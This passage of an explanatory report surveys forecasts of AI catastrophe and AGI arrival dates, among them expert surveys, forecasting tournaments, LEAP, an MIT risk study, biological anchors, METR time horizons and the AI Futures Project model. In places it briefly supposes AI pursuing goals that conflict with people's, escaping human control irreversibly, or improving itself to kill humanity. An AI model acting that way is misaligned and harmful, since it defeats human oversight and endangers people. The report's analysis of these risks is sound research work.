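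Her best evidence is that respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5% chance of extinction or disempowerment, the same as respondents overall. Only about 10% of respondents called the subject a particular interest. Researchers who were interested in the subject and worried about it may well have been more likely to take part, but they can't have produced the 5% median on their own.

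The check doesn't rule out every bias, since people who had thought little about the matter and ignored the invitation might have answered differently. Grace also found some biases in the opposite direction. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond, and those who did expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents and gave higher chances of extinction or disempowerment.

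Her defence may not cover the latest figures. Between the 2023 and 2024 rounds, the response rate fell from 15% to 10% and the median answer to the general extinction question doubled. Researchers may have become more worried, or the less worried ones may have stopped replying. Repeating the check on people who had given AI little thought would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Who is missing from the sample

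AI Impacts accepts that its sample probably contains too few people from the companies building the most advanced systems. It finds researchers through their publications, and those companies now publish less at the venues it uses. Grace's *FAQ* does not discuss this problem.

Employees of those companies might give earlier dates, though they have a financial stake in the technology as well as inside knowledge of it. Palisade Research, a non-profit, has published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* ("There is a chance of human extinction, says former researcher at big AI labs") reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and Irving at about half. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts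 and says they are not representative.

### Builders as forecasters

Knowing how to build AI systems doesn't make someone good at predicting them. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this and cite earlier research in which experts forecast poorly in their own subjects. Other researchers have assembled panels of people with good forecasting records, but these people usually know less about the technology.

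The probabilities may be even less reliable than the dates, because people have little practice estimating the risk of something that has never happened. In a related study, college graduates gave almost a million times lower estimates of extinction risk from AI when researchers first showed them the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Grace replies that only one study has found this effect, and that AI researchers who meant "one in a million" would have entered 0% or 1%, not 5%. She adds that those who have thought most about the subject give similar or slightly higher figures, which would be strange if a little more reflection made people lower their estimates so much.

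Her reply makes it unlikely that the researchers meant something far below 5%, but it doesn't show that 5% is right, and she doesn't claim that it is. She calls the forecasts rough estimates. She defends the survey by arguing that it disproves the belief that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, and that governments have to act on somebody's guess about the future anyway. The first argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on the accuracy of the forecasts.

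### How old answers affect the dates

AI Impacts' latest results were already 21 months old when it published them. In April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still used the 2047 date from 2023 as the latest figure from a large survey. None of the surveyed researchers had seen the AI systems of 2026. Those surveyed in 2023 expected AI to take 27 years to solve a problem like the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge says he proved the hypothesis with Claude three years after that survey.

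More recent data are much weaker. The publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers online from 1 to 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* ("Researchers warn about AI's greatest risk"). Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% within three to five, so about two-thirds thought it already existed or would by 2031.

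Cybernews also asked whether AI that can improve itself might pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 30% found this very plausible. Of all the questions in these surveys, this is the closest to asking whether AI will be an existential threat by about 2030. But "major risk" and "very plausible" are too vague to turn into a probability of catastrophe.

The Cybernews survey suggests that a new AI Impacts round would produce a date earlier than 2042. It can't show how much earlier, because it covered only 103 people and used a looser definition than HLMI.

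## How likely do forecasting panels think an AI catastrophe is by 2030?

Forecasting panels put the chance that AI kills a large part of humanity by 2030 at about 1% or less, and the chance that it causes extinction by then far lower. The lowest estimate, one in a million for extinction, comes from superforecasters, people who have made unusually accurate predictions in scored tournaments. AI experts put the same risk at one in 5,000. In a separate study, AI experts gave estimates above 20%, but for much smaller disasters.

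The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, asked about 2030 directly in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it started in 2025. In both, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, within five years. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people would be left. The table gives the median estimates of the chance that AI causes each.

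| Who answered | Event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of people die | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Over 10% of people die | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | Over 10% of people die | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
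| LEAP experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | Over 10% of people die | 1% | 5% | 10% |

None of these figures covers permanent disempowerment that leaves most people alive. This explains part of the difference between the panels and Paul Christiano, who gives a 15% chance of an irreversible loss of control by September 2029. It can't explain all of it, because even if such a loss of control had only a one-in-ten chance of killing 800 million people by the end of 2030, his estimate would imply at least a 1.5% chance of that many deaths, which is higher than any figure in the 2030 column.

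### The 2022 tournament

The tournament ran from June through October 2022 with 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts on various risks. About 30 of the experts specialized in AI. Participants worked in teams through four stages, discussing and revising their forecasts and writing down their reasons. The organizers rewarded both accuracy and good written arguments.

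The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters', but their estimate for 2100 was only eight times as high. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the superforecasters considered nuclear weapons 50 times as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2030, but only about twice as likely by 2100. They considered AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction by 2100.

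Both groups expected nearly all the danger from AI to come after 2030. If the experts' 3% risk for the century were spread evenly over the years, about 0.3% would fall before the end of 2030. They gave 0.02%, which is 15 times less. Spreading the answers of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed evenly gives roughly 1% by 2030. If those researchers expect the risk to come similarly late, the figure for 2030 should be below 0.1%.

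The superforecasters also thought AI was 100 times as likely to kill a tenth of humanity by 2030 as to cause extinction. Some participants argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organize, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. Others replied that AI systems might improve themselves until they found a way, and that they would need to succeed only once.

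After the tournament, the organizers asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, defining AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world about as profoundly. On that assumption, the superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3% for superforecasters and 7% for experts. So people who assume AGI will exist can still disagree a lot about its effects, and many of them think extinction might come after 2100.

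Individual answers varied enormously around the medians. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* compares high and low answers in four categories of extinction risk up to 2100. In each category, the answer at the 95th percentile was at least 66,500 times the answer at the 5th, and in one it was 489,000 times as high. The ratios exclude people who answered exactly zero, most of whom were superforecasters.

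Although the participants thought an AI catastrophe was unlikely, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organizers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different existential risks. They also gave AI the largest share of 100 additional researchers' time. The superforecasters put AI second, after nuclear weapons, only when they had to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks. They seem to have thought that AI was neglected, even if it was not the greatest danger.

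The tournament's forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its estimates for 2030 therefore predate the AI advances that drew wide attention to that year.

### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

Forecasting tournaments normally reward people who turn out to be right. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that this doesn't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to pay the winners. Someone who cared only about the prize would always answer 0%, since they could collect it only if humanity survived. Another problem is that most participants will be dead before anyone knows the answers to questions about 2100.

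The organizers instead offered participants money for arguments that persuaded others and for correctly predicting smaller events that might come before a catastrophe, such as a limited nuclear exchange. For forecasts about years after 2030, they used reciprocal scoring, which *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* describes as a challenge to top forecasters to predict each other's judgements.

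Each participant gave their own forecast and also guessed the median forecasts of the other superforecasters and experts. The guesses were scored by how close they came to the actual medians, and the participant's own forecast didn't affect this score. Suppose one participant thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction by 2100 and guesses medians of 2% for superforecasters and 6% for AI experts. Another thinks the chance is 0.1% and guesses 0.5% and 3%. The actual medians were 0.38% and 3%, so the second participant gets the better score.

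Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting each other's answers. It is meant to encourage careful forecasting, since forecasters who expect the others to weigh the evidence carefully should find that doing the same is the best way to guess their answers. But a whole panel can make the same mistake, and the scoring would then reward whoever best predicted it.

The participants with the best reciprocal scores gave lower estimates. Among AI experts in the top fifth, the median for extinction by 2030 was 0.0003%, compared with 0.02% for all AI experts, and the median for 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3%. That group had only five people, so the exact figures mean little. Superforecasters in the top fifth gave the same figure for 2030 as all superforecasters, but 0.088% instead of 0.38% for 2100. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports the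 same pattern for risks from all sources.

The superforecasters were better at predicting others' answers, but that is not a strong reason to adopt their less worried forecasts. There is some evidence that people with this skill also predict near-term events well, but nobody knows whether this extends to events decades away. Hadshar also points out that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. They were no better than the experts at predicting what experts would say.

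Reciprocal scoring also puts people with unusual opinions at a disadvantage, even if they are right. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the participants most convinced of the danger from AI expected other people's long-range forecasts to be higher than they were. Someone who holds a minority view and assumes that others see the evidence the same way will get a poor reciprocal score.

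The forecasts for 2030 don't need reciprocal scoring, because people can check them in 2031. But if humanity survives, that check will barely help to decide between the two groups, because forecasts of 0.0001% and 0.02% will both have been almost exactly right.

Metaculus, the public forecasting site, has the same difficulty with questions about extinction. Its question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) uses the same threshold as the tournament. In October 2025, the 76 people who had answered gave a 2% chance, between the estimates of the tournament's superforecasters and its AI experts. For comparison, Hadshar lists an earlier Metaculus figure of 1.9% for human extinction from AI by 2100.

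### When LEAP's panel expects AGI

LEAP is a three-year project that sends monthly questions to AI scientists, people in the industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, as well as members of the American public. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast when AGI would arrive, using a more precise definition than most.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions. First, in every mainly non-physical occupation, it must be able to outperform a 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 human performance, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. Second, it must cost no more to run than five times what people would charge for the same work. A footnote sets a higher standard, describing a system that exceeds top human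 performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Anyone relying on the footnote would think the panel was forecasting when a more capable system would arrive.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

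These years don't account for the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Adjusting for it by multiplying the experts' figures by 80% gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance would reach 50% in about 2057. These figures are approximate because the median answers to two questions may not come from the same people. The experts gave no figure for 2030, but it must be lower than the 20% for 2039, and is probably much lower.

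LEAP's date is surprisingly late compared with the 2042 that AI researchers gave AI Impacts for high-level machine intelligence. LEAP's AGI should be easier to build, since it doesn't have to do physical work and can cost five times as much as a person, while high-level machine intelligence has to be cheaper than people at every task. Some of the difference may come from the wording of LEAP's question, which is about when most of the panel will *agree* that AGI exists. People could keep arguing for years after it arrived. Musk and LeCun already disagree about whether superintelligence has arrived.

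The same experts thought AI might transform the world sooner than this. On the statistician Nate Silver's scale of technologies' importance, they gave an average 24% chance that AI will rank with agriculture by 2040 and an 11% chance that it will rank with the rise of humans. Together these make a 35% chance of something like transformative AI by 2040, compared with about 20% for AGI a year earlier. Part of the difference may come from comparing an average with a median, but many panellists may also think that AI could transform the world without being able to do every office job.

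Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025) noted in LEAP's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, that the great majority of forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The panel may have been too cautious. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems, so if Alpöge's proof with Claude is correct, this happened about a year after the forecast.

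### What LEAP's panel says about a catastrophe

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, LEAP asked experts about catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives their answers for two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid-progress scenario it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance that AI will cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid.

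The institute says that rapid progress would raise the risk roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. The experts who answered evidently thought AI would have to be very capable before it could kill hundreds of millions of people within four years.

The 1% applies only if AI can do almost everything better than people by 2030. The institute did not publish a figure without such a condition, and to calculate one, a reader needs to know how likely the panel thinks rapid progress is.

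On average, LEAP's experts predicted that 23% of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of the state of AI. LEAP's first report originally misreported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. After readers pointed out the error, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report in November 2025 and, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*, also changed its launch announcement. A blogger who writes as titotal discussed the problem with the institute and published a full explanation.

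The difference matters because an answer of 23% is compatible with anything from no chance to an almost 46% chance that most of the panel will call progress rapid. Three panellists with different expectations could all give that answer. One is certain that AI in 2030 will be a borderline case and that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", so she sees no chance of a majority. Another sees a 23% chance of a breakthrough so obvious that everybody will choose "rapid", and expects no votes for it otherwise. A third sees an almost 46% chance of a bare majority for "rapid", and also expects no votes for it otherwise.

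One critic also complained that even the slowest scenario described something close to AGI, so panellists who expected less had no suitable option. The institute's description of slow progress, with AI as an assistant, sounds much more modest. If panellists read the scenario as the critic did, even the 0.08% estimate is for a world with fairly advanced AI.

The uncertainty about the 23% chance of rapid progress changes the 2030 estimate by only a fraction of a percentage point. If all other progress carried the same risk as the slow scenario, a 23% chance of rapid progress would put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at about 0.3%. A 46% chance would put it at 0.5%, and a 0% chance at 0.08%. Moderate progress would presumably carry more risk than slow progress, so these figures may be a little low, but the total can't exceed 1% unless moderate progress is more dangerous than rapid progress.

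Only some of those catastrophes would end in extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' estimate for extinction by 2030 was about a seventeenth of their estimate for a catastrophe. Applying that ratio to 0.3% gives slightly less than 0.02%, or about one in 6,000. This is a guess, because it applies one group's ratio to another group's estimate, but it is very close to the AI experts' own extinction estimate from 2022.

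These forecasts show no sign that experts on forecasting panels have become more worried since ChatGPT. The AI experts in the tournament gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 without assuming any particular speed of progress, while LEAP's experts gave 10% even when assuming rapid progress. But the two groups are very different. The earlier one was about 30 AI specialists who had chosen to join a tournament about existential risk, whereas LEAP's panel includes economists and policy researchers, many of whom may have thought much less about it.

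LEAP's forecasters disagreed about whether a disaster would ever get that large, and some expected smaller accidents to frighten governments into acting first. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Such a restriction would be some evidence that governments can respond, but not that they had responded well. Metaculus forecasters gave an 80% chance that the policy response would be insufficient if AI killed more than a million people before 2050.

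The panel thinks smaller disasters are far more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2031. Multiplying these figures gives a chance of about 16% to 18% by 2031. The forecasters most often imagined AI causing cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure.

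### The MIT study's much higher figures

The most alarming forecasts for 2030 come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, in which AI experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland led the study. The experts came from 37 countries, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). They answered in late 2025, so their forecasts are slightly older than LEAP's.

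The researchers used the Delphi method, which is meant to let experts learn from each other without deferring to whoever is most famous or talks the most. Participants answer anonymously, read the others' ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. In this study, the experts rated severity only for the risks they knew most about.

They gave two sets of answers, one assuming business as usual and one assuming that companies and governments make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

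| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With practical efforts to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Centralization of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI with goals that conflict with people's | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The study counted an event as a catastrophe if it caused a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy or privacy. The COVID-19 pandemic, which killed several million people, meets the first threshold, and Hurricane Katrina, which did more than $100 billion in damage, meets the second. Ordinary crime might come close to the second as well. If AI progress is rapid, LEAP's experts saw a one-in-four chance that Americans will report at least $93 billion in cybercrime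 losses to the FBI in 2031.

A million people are about one in 8,000 of those alive, which is far short of extinction. The tournament's threshold for a catastrophe was 800 times higher. The study gives this as one reason the tournament's estimates for 2030, 0.01% to 0.35%, were so much lower than its own.

It is harder to tell how much of the risk from intangible harms is existential. The experts gave false information a 12.8% chance of causing a catastrophe, and they were probably thinking more of damage to democracy than of a million deaths. The study's scale lists a global collapse of democracy or authoritarian "lock-in" alongside one million deaths, but the authors concede that lock-in might belong alongside 100 million. If it were permanent and worldwide, it would be an existential catastrophe. Some of the 18% for centralization of power could therefore be existential risk, but the study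 doesn't show how much because the experts gave one probability for the whole category.

The 18 figures also can't be combined into an overall probability, because the risks overlap. A plague that terrorists designed with AI could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, and a race between companies might be the reason the terrorists had access to the AI. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. According to the paper, the experts did not estimate that chance, and the outcomes are probably correlated.

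Even allowing for its lower threshold, the MIT study is hard to reconcile with LEAP. LEAP's experts implied a chance of about 16% by 2031 that AI causes any event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion. The MIT study's experts gave a higher figure to dangerous capabilities alone, though that risk would have to kill a million people to count on deaths alone. Intangible harms, which LEAP's question left out, may explain some of the difference. The format could explain more of it. People who judge 24 dangers one at a time have to imagine each in detail, and they may give each a higher probability than they would if they had to fit all 24 into a single forecast.

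## How are dates calculated from trends in AI progress?

To calculate a date from a trend, a forecaster picks something measurable, estimates how far it must rise before a certain kind of AI exists, and works out when it will get there. The newest forecasts of this kind give far earlier dates than surveys and panels do. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, predicted that AI good enough to replace an AI company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. The AI Impacts survey gives 2042 for HLMI, and LEAP's median expert gave 2050 for AGI. These dates are all for capabilities, not for a catastrophe.

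### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, released a draft report to estimate when someone could afford to train transformative AI. Kurzweil had compared the price of computing with the speed of the brain, which indicates when a computer could run something like a brain. Cotra instead looked at training, which takes far more computing than running the finished system.

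Nobody knows how much computing the training would take, so Cotra used biology for rough comparisons, which she called anchors. On her central estimate, the brain does about 10¹⁵ calculations per second. A person has lived for about a billion seconds by the age of 32, so a machine that learned as efficiently as a person would need about 10²⁴ calculations. Her highest anchor is the total done by all the nervous systems in humanity's evolutionary past, which she estimated at about 10⁴¹ calculations. Her other anchors lie between these two. Most start with a neural network about as powerful as the brain and estimate how much data it would need to learn from.

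Each anchor could be wrong by several powers of ten, so Cotra gave each a range of values and a weight for how plausible she found it. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, the weights add up to 90%, and the other 10% is for the possibility that all the anchors are much too low. Together, the ranges and weights give the probability that a given amount of computing would be enough.

Cotra then estimated how much computing a developer could afford in each later year. That amount grows because computing gets cheaper, better algorithms need less of it, and companies spend more. She assumed roughly that the price of computing halves every two and a half years, better algorithms halve the amount needed at the same rate, and spending on the largest training run doubles every two years. Together, these trends make the affordable amount grow about tenfold every two and a half years. At that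 rate, a developer who could afford 10²⁵ calculations in 2025 could afford the equivalent of 10³⁰ by about 2038. If the anchors implied a 40% chance that 10³⁰ was enough, the chance of transformative AI by 2038 would also be 40%.

Cotra's full calculation gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, according to *Ajeya Cotra*, a wiki page that collects passages from the blog Astral Codex Ten. She warned in *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that introduced her report, that the numbers were "very much in flux". In 2022 she moved her own median estimate to an earlier date, 2040, and gave a 15% chance by 2030. She had decided that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to transform the world, and existing methods had kept improving as developers used more computing power.

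The highest and lowest anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, which is more than 40 years of growth at the rates above. The date therefore depends heavily on the anchors' weights, which no data could settle. The wiki page describes the model as explicit but every decision about how to build or use it as intuitive. Holden Karnofsky, who summarized the model for lay readers in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, still considered it the most informative forecast he knew of. Critics could at least see which assumption they disagreed with and change it.

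Some researchers doubt that more computing will be enough to produce AGI. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) cites a March 2025 survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve too, so the survey is weaker evidence against her method than it sounds.

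Tim Dettmers, who studies the efficiency of AI hardware, objects that Nvidia's chips are improving more slowly. He calculated that one new generation tripled performance for 1.7 times the power, while the next multiplied it by only 2.5 for the same increase in power and needed twice the chip area. In December 2025 he predicted that AI progress would stall by 2027. If computing stops getting cheaper, companies can compensate for a while by spending more, but they can't keep doubling their spending forever.

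### Measuring AI by the length of its tasks

METR's time horizons are a more direct measure than biological anchors, which don't take into account how capable today's systems are. METR collects tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and times skilled people doing them. It then runs AI systems on the same tasks and records how often each system succeeds. The longer a task takes people, the less often the systems complete it. METR fits a curve to the results to find each system's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it would succeed half the time. A system with a 16-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a person two working days, though the system itself may finish in minutes.

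In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024 and about every 196 days since 2019. METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its horizon to be "at least 16 hours".

To turn this into a date, a forecaster has to choose which horizon matters. One choice is a working year, about 2,000 hours, because a system that could complete year-long projects might be able to do much of an AI company's research. That is 125 times longer than 16 hours, or just under seven doublings.

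| If the horizon doubles every | It reaches one working year in | It reaches three working years in |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | December 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| Four months | July 2028 | January 2029 |
| 196 days | December 2029 | October 2030 |

Tripling the required horizon adds about 1.6 doublings, which delays the date by five months at the fastest rate and ten at the slowest. The choice of doubling time matters much more, as it did for Kurzweil's date. It moves the date for a horizon of one working year by two years, although both rates come from the same data.

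The starting point is also uncertain. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks are too short to test the best models properly. If the true horizon in March was 64 hours, every date in the table should be two doublings earlier. Because of this limit, nobody can tell from these measurements whether the horizon has kept doubling every 89 days since March.

Few companies would give a year-long project to a system that fails half the time, especially if the failure might go unnoticed. In METR's early results, the horizon for 80% success was about a fifth as long as the one for 50%. Requiring 80% would delay the projected date by about 2.3 doublings, or 7 to 15 months at the rates in the table. But if a company can easily check the results, it can run several copies of the system and keep a result that works, so even a 50% success rate might be enough.

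Time horizons also depend on how easy the work is to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are cheap and easy to verify, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from inside AI companies. A 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks would then correspond to about eight working weeks on the easily checked tasks and between five and eight hours on ordinary company work. A forecaster who cares about ordinary work would therefore add one or two doublings to the example. If the easily checked tasks are enough to speed up AI research, the relevant date could be more than four doublings earlier.

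All these calculations assume that each doubling takes the same amount of time. People who can manage a one-year project can usually manage a two-year project, so the later doublings may be easier for AI as well. If so, the horizon would double more quickly over time, and the dates in the table would be too late.

### The AI Futures Project's model

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. It published a new forecasting model at the end of 2025 and has revised its forecasts several times since.

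The model simulates "effective compute", the amount of computing in a training run multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI does more of the coding at an AI company. Later it also acquires research taste, or judgement about which experiments are worth running. Both speed up research, which improves the algorithms and raises effective compute further. The forecasters choose a range of plausible values for each part of this process and run many simulations to produce a range of dates.

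The first milestone is an automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the medians as of April 2026. Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

METR's measurements account for much of the change. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut the 80%-success horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. At a four-month doubling time, that change alone moves the forecast about six months earlier.

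In August, however, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said it was unclear what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be long enough. The group added two other methods and gave the most weight to one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

An uplift of 1 means that AI is no help, so the method extrapolates the amount above 1. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028.

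The result depends a lot on the present uplift, which is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2. METR thinks that is too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 would move the date to about May 2029, and 1.04 would move it to spring 2030.

Kokotajlo's doubling time is based partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The first figure is the median for 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is an average from a later survey. Some of the increase may therefore come from surveying different people and comparing a median with an average.

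The third method extends the trend in the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many tests of AI into one score. The AI Futures Project found it encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates. But the same people chose the numbers for each method, and Lifland had already seen results from a simplified uplift model when he chose his. The authors accept that they may have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

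A commenter on the August update made the more basic objection that evidence of how much AI helps programmers may not show when it could replace them, since a tool might make them 20 times faster and still be useless without them. A speedup that large would probably require AI to do nearly all the coding itself, but the last few tasks might be the hardest to automate.

Each forecaster adjusts the model's output using their own judgement. Lifland makes his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes and for shortages of training data. He also did this with the group's previous model, and believes his later date for a similar milestone now looks more accurate than the model's. Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was overconfident and reduced it to 60%.

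All these forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The forecasters had not made this clear before August. Their supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, such as government intervention, but the forecasters hadn't thought much about the question, and some were explicitly assuming no such slowdowns. Anyone who thinks such a slowdown is likely should expect later dates, even if they agree with the forecasters about the technology.

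### Why some reports still give 2034

In October 2026, Voss reported that Kokotajlo had pushed his AGI forecast back to 2034 and expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s. Voss correctly dated these forecasts to January but presented them as current. By October, the group had published two updates, both of which moved its forecasts earlier.

The dates also don't seem to have been Kokotajlo's even in January, when his median for an automated coder was late 2029. The early 2030s matches Lifland's median, and the group's website originally used Lifland's settings by default. On 27 January, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) tried to correct such misunderstandings in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The website now uses Kokotajlo's settings by default to reduce the confusion.

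### How AI research by AI changes the calculation

A simple extrapolation assumes that recent trends will continue. If AI speeds up the research that improves AI, progress will accelerate, and a straight line through past data will give dates that are too late.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI would have to speed up software progress to double the overall pace of AI progress. Progress comes from more training computing and from better software. Suppose each has contributed one unit of progress a year, two in total. To reach four units while computing still contributes one, software would have to contribute three, triple its earlier rate. Cotra thinks the real factor is about 2.5 to 3, but uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the measured speed-up.

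Researchers also need computing to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that their labour and this computing are about equally important, and uses a standard economic formula in which output rises with the square root of labour. Doubling software progress would therefore take four times as much labour. Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so they need more and more help to keep up the faster pace. Cotra estimates a speed-up of perhaps ten times, but considers this very uncertain.

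Ten times as much labour in this sense achieves more than ten times as many employees would, because a team of ten rarely does ten times the work of one person. Cotra compares the increase to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside.

Whether the process keeps accelerating depends on two opposing effects. Better AI lets researchers work faster, but the remaining improvements get harder to find. If the first effect is stronger, each round of progress comes sooner than the last, which is what Good meant by an intelligence explosion. If the second is stronger, the acceleration fades. It could also fade if there is too little computing power for experiments, since even a very fast researcher has to wait for results.

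### Is it already happening?

The most detailed evidence comes from METR researchers who worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but they wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that earlier rate. They also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

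Their main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4, so the interval understates the uncertainty. METR suggests the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

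The index may also exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. METR acknowledges both problems, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI", 2026).

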